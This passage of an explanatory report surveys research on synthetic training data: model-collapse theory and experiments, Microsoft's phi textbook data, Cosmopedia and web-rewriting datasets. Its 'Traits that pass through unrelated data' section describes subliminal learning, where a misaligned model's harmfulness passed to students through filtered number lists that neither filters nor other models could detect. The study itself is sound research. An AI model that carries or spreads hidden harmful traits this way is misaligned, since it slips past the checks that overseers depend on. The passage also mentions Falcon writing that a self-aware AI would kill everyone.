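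Training on a fixed budget lowers accuracy, but the decline soon stops. A fixed budget better describes a lab whose computing power grows more slowly than the web.

Kazdan and colleagues then asked at what number of real examples adding synthetic ones starts to do harm. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and answers from Nvidia, had the tuned model generate 100,000 more answers, and kept the 55,000 that weren't too long. Then they fine-tuned the model again on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic examples lowered the loss on real data, and the best number to add was also around 1,024. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic data almost always did harm. Purely real datasets even beat mixed ones that contained ten times as many real examples.

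That last result does not fit the bell-curve calculation, in which adding synthetic data to a large real sample does little harm. Adding a synthetic batch the size of the real one raises the variance by a quarter, far less than losing nine tenths of the real data would. The synthetic answers must have had systematic errors that adding more of them could not average out.

### When a constant share of the data is wrong

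*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on this kind of systematic error. Its main result, that even one synthetic example per 1,000 can stop larger datasets from improving a model, seems to directly contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

Their basic setting is linear regression with d features. Real examples pair the features with a correct answer plus random noise of variance σ². Synthetic examples come from a source whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared gap between the wrong rule and the right one. The model trains on n examples, a share p of them synthetic, without knowing which are which. When n is much larger than d, its error on real data is approximately

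σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term is the usual error from having limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. The second does not depend on n, so once the first term is small, more data with the same proportion of synthetic examples will not reduce the error much further.

The "1 in 1,000" headline leaves out the size of that floor, which matters a great deal. With 100 features, noise of variance 1 and a mismatch c² of 0.1, the floor is 0.025 if half the data are synthetic, and the model's sampling error falls to that level at 4,000 examples. If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, the floor is 0.0000001, and the sampling error doesn't fall to that level until a billion examples. The theorem concerns what happens as the data grow without limit, when the sampling error eventually falls below any floor.

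The group also tested language models by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on BabiStories, a remake of TinyStories by a different generator, and having it write its own version from the same prompts. They then trained new models on mixtures containing 0.1% to 100% synthetic stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional tokens. The researchers expect the improvement to level off eventually, as their theory predicts, but these runs did not reach that point. They describe the synthetic stories as high quality, which in their formula means a small c².

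A bigger model may not help. When trained only on synthetic stories, models with 166 and 204 million parameters had lower loss than the 124-million-parameter model until the training set passed about 10 billion tokens, and higher loss beyond about 30 billion. In the theory, a larger model fits the wrong rule more closely once it has enough examples of that rule.

Dohmatob and colleagues disagree with Gerstgrasser and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because both groups derive an error that levels off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the amount of real data fixed as synthetic data accumulates, and the error settles at 1.645 times what the real data alone would give. They count this as avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues let the dataset grow with the synthetic share held constant, so the amount of real data grows too. A model trained on the real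 data alone would keep improving indefinitely, and they call it collapse when a model trained on the mixture stops improving.

The stronger result assumes that the synthetic source stays wrong by the same amount however much data there is, and that the synthetic share does not shrink. Neither assumption always holds. If developers train a better generator each year, c² falls over time. But a web filled with the output of one popular model, including its habitual mistakes, would come close to meeting both.

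The formula also explains when synthetic data are worth adding. The alternative is to train on the real examples alone, which gives an error of σ²d/((1−p)n). Comparing the two, the mixture is better as long as

n < σ²d / (p(1−p)c²).

In the example with half the data synthetic, the break-even point is 4,000 examples in total, 2,000 of them real. Below that, the synthetic examples help because they remove more error from noise than their wrong rule adds, and above it they do harm. Kazdan and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 fit this pattern, with a break-even point of about 1,000 real examples. They note the similarity to Dohmatob and colleagues' theory.

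### Image generators and fresh photographs

A team at Rice University and Stanford had been studying mixtures of real and synthetic data with image generators since 2023. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) named the damage Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. The team compared three feedback loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trains on generated images and the same set of real ones. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on generated images and real ones that no earlier model has seen.

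Most of the experiments used StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. The researchers scored the generated images on precision (how realistic they are), recall (how much of the variety in the real images they cover), and Fréchet inception distance, or FID (the overall gap between the generated and real collections, where lower is better).

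In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces became stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. Many image tools steer the generator towards its most typical images because people prefer how they look. When the researchers did this, the images stayed realistic but lost variety faster, until the model produced roughly one version of each digit. Beam search similarly produces more probable text with less variety.

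Two teams disagreed about what the augmentation loop shows. In the experiment on faces, Alemohammad and colleagues kept all 70,000 photographs and let the pool of synthetic images grow with every generation, so the data in effect accumulated. FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

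Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse. Neither team disputed the other's measurements. Alemohammad and colleagues in effect counted any increase in error as collapse, while the Gerstgrasser team counted only an increase without limit. By their own formal definition, though, Alemohammad and colleagues have the weaker case, because it requires the distance from the real images to grow with each generation, and a curve that has flattened no longer meets that requirement. Still, a face generator whose FID doubles and then levels off has become worse, which matters to a developer trying to improve it.

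The fresh data loop gave the most hopeful results. Later models settled at a level of quality that depended only on the number of real and synthetic images per generation and on how strongly the generator favoured typical images, regardless of how good the first model was. A modest amount of synthetic data improved the models, but too much harmed them. The ratio of synthetic to real data at which harm began fell as the amount of real data grew.

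Estimating the mean of a bell curve shows why fresh real data work better than fixed real data. Suppose each model trains on m real draws and m draws from the previous model. If every generation reuses the same real draws, their sampling error never averages out, and drawing from the previous model adds more noise. The variance of the estimated mean settles at 1.33/m, a third higher than with the real draws alone. If each generation gets new real draws, the variance settles at 0.67/m, a third lower, because the synthetic draws carry some information from earlier real draws that the current model doesn't train on.

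### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute several disputes, including the one over the face generator, to differing definitions of "model collapse". They manually reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some switched between several. The definitions fall into three groups. One concerns the average loss on real data, another the shape of the distribution, and the third the value of additional data.

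| Family | What counts as collapse | What happened in chains or mixtures that kept real data |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | It rises catastrophically | Not for the stories, molecules or faces |
| Average loss | It rises at all | Yes for faces, no for stories |
| Average loss | It grows without limit | No, if errors are pure chance |
| Shape | Variety shrinks towards zero | No; a bell curve with n = 100 loses 1.6% of its variance |
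| Shape | Distinct kinds of example vanish or blend together | Not for the main kinds of face |
| Shape | Rare examples disappear | Partly; glasses vanished from generated faces |
| Shape | Models invent things that real data never contain | Yes; the cross-hatched pattern in faces, though fainter |
| Value of data | More data help less than they would if all were real | Yes, with a constant synthetic share |

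Schaeffer and colleagues then weighed the 28 papers by how closely their set-ups matched the way labs pretrain large models. They assume that computing power, dataset sizes and data quality keep rising, that synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, and that the real share falls. On those assumptions, they forecast that average loss will neither explode nor grow without limit. They think that minority groups will often be the ones harmed when rare cases disappear, and that synthetic data may change how much models gain from more data. They leave open whether the real share will fall to zero.

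The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, retitled *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, has the same abstract. In it, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that predictions of disaster have drawn attention away from more likely harms. Their case against those predictions is strong, because nearly all of them come from training chains that delete the real data.

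*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) agrees with them that the field has no settled definition of collapse, but objects to their use of average loss over many chains, because a lab can afford to train only one. The paper instead defines a chain as collapsed if, after infinitely many generations, its parameters are almost certain to be off by more than some fixed amount, even when the datasets are very large. By this definition, the bell-curve chain still collapses when new data replaces old, because its spread always shrinks to zero. It does not collapse when data accumulates, because the error is at most about 1.6/n, which larger datasets can make as small as one likes. The stricter definition therefore doesn't change the main conclusion, at least in this example.

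*When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review of the earlier research, is more pessimistic. It argues that adding fixed or fresh real data helps only temporarily, because good real data are often scarce and the balance with synthetic data is hard to maintain. The models' behavior in the fresh data loop doesn't support this, since they stayed stable for as long as they received new images. The warning about supply is reasonable, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues grant that someone might prefer to be over-cautious, in case poor synthetic text floods the web before anyone notices the damage.

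### How much fresh data is enough

If new real data keep arriving, the bell-curve example gives an exact answer for the mean. Each model trains on n draws, of which a share r are new real ones and the rest come from the previous model. An old error passes to the next generation multiplied by 1 − r, and each generation adds sampling noise of variance 1/n. The variance settles at

1 / (n·r·(2 − r)).

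The number of fresh real draws is n·r, and the chain ends up as accurate as a model trained on 2 − r times that many real draws. With 100 fresh draws and 900 synthetic ones, it is as accurate as a model trained on 190 real draws. Alemohammad and colleagues found the same tendency when they simulated bell curves. Synthetic data always helped in their simulations if the generator did not favour typical examples.

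Any share of fresh real data above zero keeps the error from growing without limit, but the resulting model may still be useless. If one draw in every 1,000 is real, a chain with 1,000 draws per generation ends up about as accurate as a model trained on two real draws. With a billion draws per generation, the same share supplies a million real ones, and the model is very accurate. As long as the generator makes no systematic mistakes, the number of fresh real examples matters much more than their share.

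If the generator makes systematic mistakes, the share of real data, r, matters too. A mistake of size b in each generation builds up to b(1 − r)/r, however large the datasets are. That is b when half the data is real, 9b when a tenth is real, and 99b when a hundredth is real. Claims that a very small amount of real data prevents collapse are therefore safest for nearly unbiased generators, and the networks in Wang and colleagues' chain were not nearly unbiased.

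Developers who know which data are real can also give them extra weight. With equal numbers of fresh real and synthetic draws, the best weight w for the real batch is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio and the positive solution of w² + w − 1 = 0. The chain is then as accurate as one with 1.62 times as many real draws, compared with 1.5 times for equal weights. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites an earlier paper titled *Golden ratio weighting prevents model collapse*.

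Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that weighting and mixing will solve the problem in practice. In their regression setting, a fixed reweighting does not remove the error floor while the synthetic source stays wrong. They found that having each new model relabel the synthetic examples before the next round restores the normal benefit of more data. But this requires real data to grow at least as fast as the synthetic data, and a reliable way to tell the two apart.

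In their simulations of five rounds with half the data real, this scheme did worse than training on the real half alone. Their formula for many rounds instead predicts an error a third lower than with the real half alone, which matches the figure for the bell curve with fresh draws. The mismatch would make sense if the simulations reused the same real examples in each round, as the face generators did with a fixed set of photographs.

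### Machine-written pages and what labs can filter

The synthetic share p of the web is hard to estimate, and the volume of model output is a poor guide to it. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, about a thousandth of what people produced, according to figures from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. But most words that people produce never appear on a public page, and neither does much of what a chatbot writes to its users. The share that matters for training is the one among the pages that a crawler collects. Generated images had already entered such collections by 2023, when Alemohammad and colleagues found output from several older generators in LAION-5B, a public set of images and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion.

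Labs can limit the damage without removing every machine-written page, because the floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula depends on the square of p, the synthetic share. If half of a new crawl is synthetic, and a filter removes 90% of the synthetic pages and no human ones, the synthetic share falls from 50% to 9% and the floor falls thirtyfold.

Filters that select only for quality affect the other factor, c². In Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, Pablo Villalobos, lead author on Epoch AI's forecast, says that the filters labs already use against spam should also catch low-quality AI text. They would miss fluent pages with subtle mistakes, which look like good human writing. Mistakes scattered at random will largely average out, but not a mistake repeated across thousands of pages because one model wrote them all.

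Detectors that look for patterns typical of machine writing can also lower p. So can watermarks, which are hidden signals that a generator adds to its output. Alemohammad and colleagues warn that a watermark is itself an artefact, and a chain of models could amplify it like the cross-hatching in the faces.

The most dependable way to filter out machine-written text is by date, because the text that the leading labs collected before chatbots became popular contains very little of it. Such an archive gives a developer the fixed real data of the accumulating chain, which is enough to keep the error bounded. But it contains nothing about events after the cut-off, and the gains in the fresh data loop came only from real examples that earlier models had not seen.

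## Textbooks and exercises written by a stronger model

In the chains and mixtures described so far, the generator was no more capable than the student. In 2023 a group at Microsoft Research had a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, write Python textbooks and exercises. They used the result to train phi-1, a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, thought that most code on the web is poor teaching material. In their view, many files make no sense without other files, many only set constants or configure buttons, and those with real logic often bury it in badly documented functions. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 files for their value to a beginner and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They then used the classifier to cut 35 billion tokens of Python code and programming questions to 6 billion.

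GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of textbooks and about 880,000 exercises. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, followed by the code.

Repetition was the main difficulty. A model given the same textbook request many times writes nearly the same lessons each time, because it favours likely text. The group borrowed a solution from TinyStories, which put a few randomly chosen words into each request and required the story to use them. For the textbooks, the group varied the topic and the intended reader, and for the exercises it varied the function's name. For example, 1,000 topics and 20 kinds of reader would give 20,000 different requests.

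Phi-1 had 1.3 billion parameters. It trained for four days on eight graphics processors, making eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, and then for seven hours on the exercises. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that come with tests, it solved 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model twelve times larger whose training set had a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%, and GPT-3.5 itself solved 47%. GPT-4o reached 90.6% by the end of 2024, so phi-1's score is no longer competitive.

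Smaller models with 350 million parameters scored 12% when trained on unfiltered code and 18% when trained on filtered code. Adding the textbooks to the filtered code gave the smallest gain, raising the score to 20%, and adding the exercises then raised it to 45%.

### Did the exercises resemble the test?

The exercises have the same form as HumanEval problems, so the jump could be due to exercises that nearly copy test problems. The group searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both sets and found four, all coincidental. It then compared the structure and meaning of the code, deleted every exercise that resembled a test problem, and retrained the model.

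The loosest definition of resemblance removed 40% of the exercises, and the score fell to 45.1%. StarCoder scored 41.5% with a helpful prompt. Gunasekar and colleagues call this a large margin, but the difference is only six problems, 74 against 68, and could well be due to chance.

Under the strictest definition of a close match, 93 test problems had none among the exercises, and phi-1 solved 25 of these and StarCoder 27. Of the 71 problems with a close match, phi-1 solved 58 and StarCoder 41. Phi-1's entire lead therefore came from problems that resembled an exercise. But when the group deleted the 42,500 closest exercises and retrained the model, it still solved 83 problems, as many as before, so it had not simply memorised the answers. More likely, phi-1 had been trained far more on this kind of task than StarCoder had.

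The group also had a separate team, with no access to the exercises, write 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 got 52% and StarCoder, a model twelve times larger, got 51%. The paper describes phi-1's score as significantly higher, which a one-point gap does not support, but matching a much larger model was still an achievement.

Doubts about the Phi series continued. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular benchmark, GSM8K, and found that several model families, including Phi, did worse on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft gave a stronger answer with phi-4 in December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model outscored much larger ones on American school mathematics competitions held after Microsoft finished collecting the training data.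 Using a new exam rules out copying, but a model trained mainly on exam problems will still look better on exams than in other uses.

### From Python to general knowledge

The Microsoft group next applied this approach to common sense and general knowledge. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had a model write about 20 billion tokens of lessons on 20,000 topics. They trained phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters like phi-1, on these lessons and the phi-1 data. They also trained a model of the same size on filtered web text and code, and another on a mixture of the two kinds of data.

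| Test | Web data only | Synthetic text and phi-1 data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |
| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| HellaSwag, the likeliest continuation | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |

The synthetic lessons greatly improved scores in mathematics, where the models answered by writing short programs, but did not improve scores on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag depends more on memorised knowledge. Llama 2, which has five times as many parameters and was trained on far more web text, scored 57.1% on HellaSwag.

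The lessons also reduced harmful output. On 86 prompts designed to provoke it, phi-1.5 gave 47 acceptable answers, while Llama 2 and Falcon, both trained on web text, each gave fewer than 20. Asked to continue a story about an AI that has just become self-aware, Falcon wrote that it would try to kill everyone, while phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand people's motives, in the tone of a psychology textbook.

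Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Fifty kinds of generated data made up 40% of those tokens, and web pages rewritten by a model made up another 15%. Together they account for only 18% of the unique tokens, but training used the main synthetic set almost 14 times and most web text about once. In smaller tests, Abdin and colleagues had found that repeating the synthetic data improved scores more than adding new web text.

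### Why the student learns, and how it can beat its generator

Like any distillation, the textbooks passed on some of what the generator had learned from its much broader training data, although they contained no new observations. The order of the text also matters. A person may write the answer to a mathematics problem above the working, so a model that learns by predicting the next token has to produce the answer before any of the reasoning. A generator writes from left to right, so each step follows from the text before it, and Abdin and colleagues argue that this makes the reasoning easier to learn. They also think that a student model recalls a fact more readily in conversation if it learned it in conversational form.

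Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% against 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% against 74.6%). A model that only imitates its teacher would not normally outscore it. The extra information came partly from documents and questions written by people, and partly from checks on the answers, such as running generated code.

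Voting was one of these checks. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer is right 75% of the time with 11 tries and 98% of the time with 101. A student trained on the majority answers learns from better answers than the generator usually gives. The phi-4 team used such votes to correct and filter questions. It dropped questions as too easy if the answers all agreed, and as too hard or unclear if they all differed.

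Voting lowers accuracy when the generator is usually wrong. If each try is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 tries is right just 2% of the time.

### Errors, missing facts and narrow habits

Scattered errors do limited damage. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's exercises had a high error rate, yet phi-1 learned to program well. If a third of the solutions to a task are wrong in different ways, the correct one is still the most common. Consistent mistakes, however, pass to the student model, as they did in the chains of models. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in the source text could severely damage the documents a model derived from it, so they cleaned their sources carefully.

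Factual recall is the clearest weakness. The phi-4 team trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data and compared it with the earlier phi-3-medium, a model of about the same size that was also trained on web text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. It also made up more facts. When rewritten web pages replaced half the synthetic data, the TriviaQA deficit shrank to 7.7 points, presumably because the pages supplied facts.

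The phi-1.5 recipe shows how synthetic data can leave out facts. It used 20 billion tokens to cover 20,000 topics, or a million tokens per topic. English Wikipedia has around seven million articles, and most of their subjects would never come up. The generator may have learned about a minor composer, but the student won't unless a prompt leads the generator to write about that composer. In the final phi-4, Abdin and colleagues therefore gave up a little performance on reasoning tests to include more web text. The model still sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name.

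Generated text is also uniform, and a model trained on it learns its patterns. Phi-1 performed much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes, which were rare in its training text. Phi-4 was poor at following strict formatting instructions and sometimes gave long, laboured answers to simple questions. Abdin and colleagues attribute both of Phi-4's problems to a training set that concentrated on questions and reasoning.

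### Cosmopedia, the open version

Microsoft released phi-1 but kept some details of the data generation secret. In February 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published Cosmopedia, an open attempt to reproduce the approach. It had 30 million textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles, totaling 25 billion tokens (Basheer, 2024, *Hugging Face Releases World’s Largest Open Synthetic Dataset*). Mixtral, an open model, generated the text. This took more than 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, according to a copy of the project's notes at Ecosyste.ms. At that rate, the 400 billion tokens that the phi-4 team generated would take more than 160,000 hours.

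The hardest part was again covering many topics with few duplicates. Hugging Face did this by varying the source text, format and intended reader across requests. It later released a second version.

Other synthetic datasets have since outperformed Cosmopedia. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a collection of rewritten web pages beat it by up to 5.1 percentage points, averaged across 14 benchmarks. DatologyAI, which made the collection, sells data curation and so has an interest in the comparison. It argues that writing from scratch is limited by the cost and quirks of large generators, while rewriting real pages covers a wider range of material for less money.

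Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and reached a similar view of textbooks. Models trained only on generated textbooks had notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when the training set was small. This is compatible with phi's high scores, because school-style benchmarks test a small part of what loss on ordinary text measures.

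### What this does for scarcity

Training data written by a stronger model can greatly reduce the amount of text a model needs. Phi-1's training set held 7 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of StarCoder's. However, phi-4 still needed human-written material. Abdin and colleagues collected tens of millions of problems from websites and other datasets, and found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

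The developer of the strongest model has no better model to generate its training data. Clearer writing and checked answers cannot supply facts that the model never read and cannot work out. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Part of the gap exists because the team trained phi-4 to decline such questions, but it rarely answered them correctly even before that training.

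Microsoft continued the phi line with Phi-4-reasoning, which reportedly learned from web data and worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Another version also handles images (VentureBeat). In November 2026 Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini in its Edge browser with Aion Instruct, a new 2.3-billion-parameter model. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced that the model would also replace Phi Silica in Windows by late January, but did not describe its training data. According to *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct* (Faisal, 2026), the model card warns against using the model as a source of world knowledge.

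A separate Microsoft team rejected the textbook approach for its larger model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with no synthetic data from language models and an effort to remove machine-written pages. The team also avoided learning from other companies' models, on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It considers such distillation quicker but thinks the resulting abilities are less robust and harder to build on through long reinforcement learning. The model solved 97.0% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. A lab with that much text and computing power can evidently do without generated textbooks, but this does not show that the textbooks would have harmed the model.

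### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies that were plain lists of one to ten numbers below 1,000. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, which had not been told it loved owls, on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

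The same happened with a more worrying trait, harmfulness. The researchers took a model that had become generally harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code and had it generate numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave harmful answers to almost 10% of unrelated questions, compared with under 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary models.

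The effect mostly disappeared when the generator and the student came from different base models, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start from the same parameters, and suppose that training moves the generator's parameters by a small step Δ, which makes it like owls more. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change when the parameters change. The generator's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that trains to match them moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two steps is

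Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the generator's step and usually moves partly along it, so its preference for owls usually grows too. The inputs affect J but not the sign of the overlap, so lists of numbers can work as well as stories about birds. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, and the overlap can then be positive or negative.

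This is also why filtering failed. The trait lies in slight preferences for some numbers over others, which encode it only relative to the shared starting parameters. Removing every mention of owls leaves these preferences in place. Cloud and colleagues asked other models to find the trait in the lists, but the models could not do so reliably.

Later studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3 and traced it to a small number of tokens where generators with different traits would have produced different continuations. Paraphrasing the prompts was often enough to suppress it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

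The calculation above does not depend on LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier that they trained without it. But the calculation covers only tiny steps, so the effect could still be too weak to notice when developers fine-tune all of a language model's parameters. This is hard to settle for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

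Phi-4 was probably safe from hidden traits of this kind, because Microsoft trained it from scratch and GPT-4o came from a different starting point. The risk is greater in post-training, when developers fine-tune a base model on text from an earlier tuned version of the same model.

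## Rewriting human text to stretch a limited supply

In grounded generation, a model works from a document that a person wrote and has to keep to its content, so the model supplies only the wording. A model that writes a textbook from scratch supplies the facts as well. Developers with a fixed stock of human text use grounded generation to get more training out of each page.

Suppose a crawler saves this text from a website: "Home | Visit | The lighthouse, which the harbour board put up in 1874 after two ships sank off the point, still has its original lens. Subscribe!" The developer gives it to a model and asks it to paraphrase the text in clear English, leave out menus and adverts, and add nothing. The model writes, "The harbour board built the lighthouse in 1874, after two ships had sunk off the point. The original lens is still in place." Asked for questions and answers about the same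 passage, it writes "Why did the harbour board build the lighthouse?" and then "Because two ships had sunk off the point." A program removes stock openings from the outputs, discards very short outputs, and adds the rest to the training data alongside the original.

All three versions contain the same facts, but a student trained only on the original learns to predict "1874" after the words "put up in", and may never learn to give the date in answer to a question. Repeating the original does not fix this, because after several passes the student has memorized the exact wording, and its loss on the page is so low that it learns almost nothing from another pass.

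Rewriting can also damage a text. The model might leave out the lens, or add that the lighthouse has saved hundreds of lives, which the student would then learn as fact. A faithful rewrite avoids both errors. This gets harder as the passage gets longer, so developers usually cut documents into pieces first.

### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) described a version of this method called WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite pages from a noisy web crawl called C4 in four styles: for a toddler, like Wikipedia, in terse and difficult language, and as questions and answers. They limited each piece to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when rewriting longer ones. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of real and rewritten text, which made pretraining about three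 times faster.

A student trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and the rewritten versions averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.3% for a student trained on 170 billion tokens of C4 alone. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from two of the tests, one of yes-or-no questions and one of truthfulness. The rewritten text also made the students slightly worse at predicting C4 itself.

Nvidia used the method on a much larger scale. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Earlier filters had discarded about 90% of the web text they processed. Su and colleagues kept more and had a 12-billion-parameter model clean up 403 billion tokens of the worst pages. The same model rewrote 451 billion tokens of the best pages in five forms, including questions and answers, condensed passages and lists of facts, producing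 an average of 3.4 synthetic tokens for each original one.

Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from this dataset. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3. Across ten tests, Su's model led by an average of only half a point, and Llama did better on six.

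DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* collection in turn beat Nvidia's synthetic text by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points when used to train models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These comparisons are between complete datasets, so it is hard to tell which kind of rewriting helped, or whether better filtering did.

### Which kinds of rewriting help

In April 2026, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face published a more controlled comparison, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They generated over a trillion tokens, varying the instructions, the generator and the source text separately. In the standard set-up, Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has 1 billion parameters, rewrote text from FineWeb-HQ, the most educational pages of a public web collection. A new student model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half from FineWeb-HQ. The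 group averaged the student's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. All the scores are low because the students were small and the training was short.

| What the student trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.82 |
| FineWeb-HQ and passages of extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| FineWeb-HQ and summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb-HQ and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
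| FineWeb-HQ and continuations of the source text | 13.73 |
| DCLM alone, the best web collection tested | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb-HQ and lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| FineWeb-HQ and varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tables | 14.83 |
| FineWeb-HQ and maths problems | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues tested eight older rewriting instructions from Nemotron-CC, BeyondWeb and ReWire. Of these, only the one for varied questions and answers, from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, beat DCLM. All four of the group's own formats (tutorials, frequently asked questions, tables and maths problems) also beat it. They conclude that most rewriting adds little to well-chosen web text.

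That conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. The students in the table that trained on rewritten text had no DCLM text, because the real half of their training data came from FineWeb-HQ. Compared with FineWeb-HQ alone, seven of the eight older instructions raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points. A developer who had only FineWeb-HQ would therefore gain from almost any kind of rewriting, but one who had DCLM might gain less. When the group mixed DCLM with tutorials rewritten from it, the score was 13.69, no better than with DCLM alone.

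The maths problems hardly improved school mathematics, where the score rose from 10.9 with DCLM to 12.4. More than half of their lead over DCLM came from SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a short passage. When the group checked 10,000 problems from SmolLM2, Hugging Face's own small model, only 57% of the equations were correct and 23% of the outputs contained no digits. Alibaba's Qwen 3 got 79% of its equations right. Yet across the four new formats, students trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

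Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to variety in the outputs. About three quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which may have helped. Either way, the student models probably learned less about arithmetic than about how to find and use information in a passage.

Most formats worked worse without real text. With synthetic text alone, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials, from 14.45 to 13.12 for frequently asked questions and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables. The score for maths problems fell by only 0.11. The group mentions model collapse as a risk, but it rewrote the text only once, so the lower scores more likely came from losing the variety of ordinary prose. A little ordinary prose seems to be enough. When the group varied the synthetic share with SmolLM2 as the generator, the average score peaked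 at 16.8 with 60% to 80% synthetic text and was still 16.7 at 90%.

FineWeb holds far more than the 21 billion tokens each student used, so none of them ran short of text. The experiment tested whether rewritten text is better than new web text. A developer who has run out of new web text needs to know whether training on rewritten text is better than training on the old text again.

### Training with a tenth of the text

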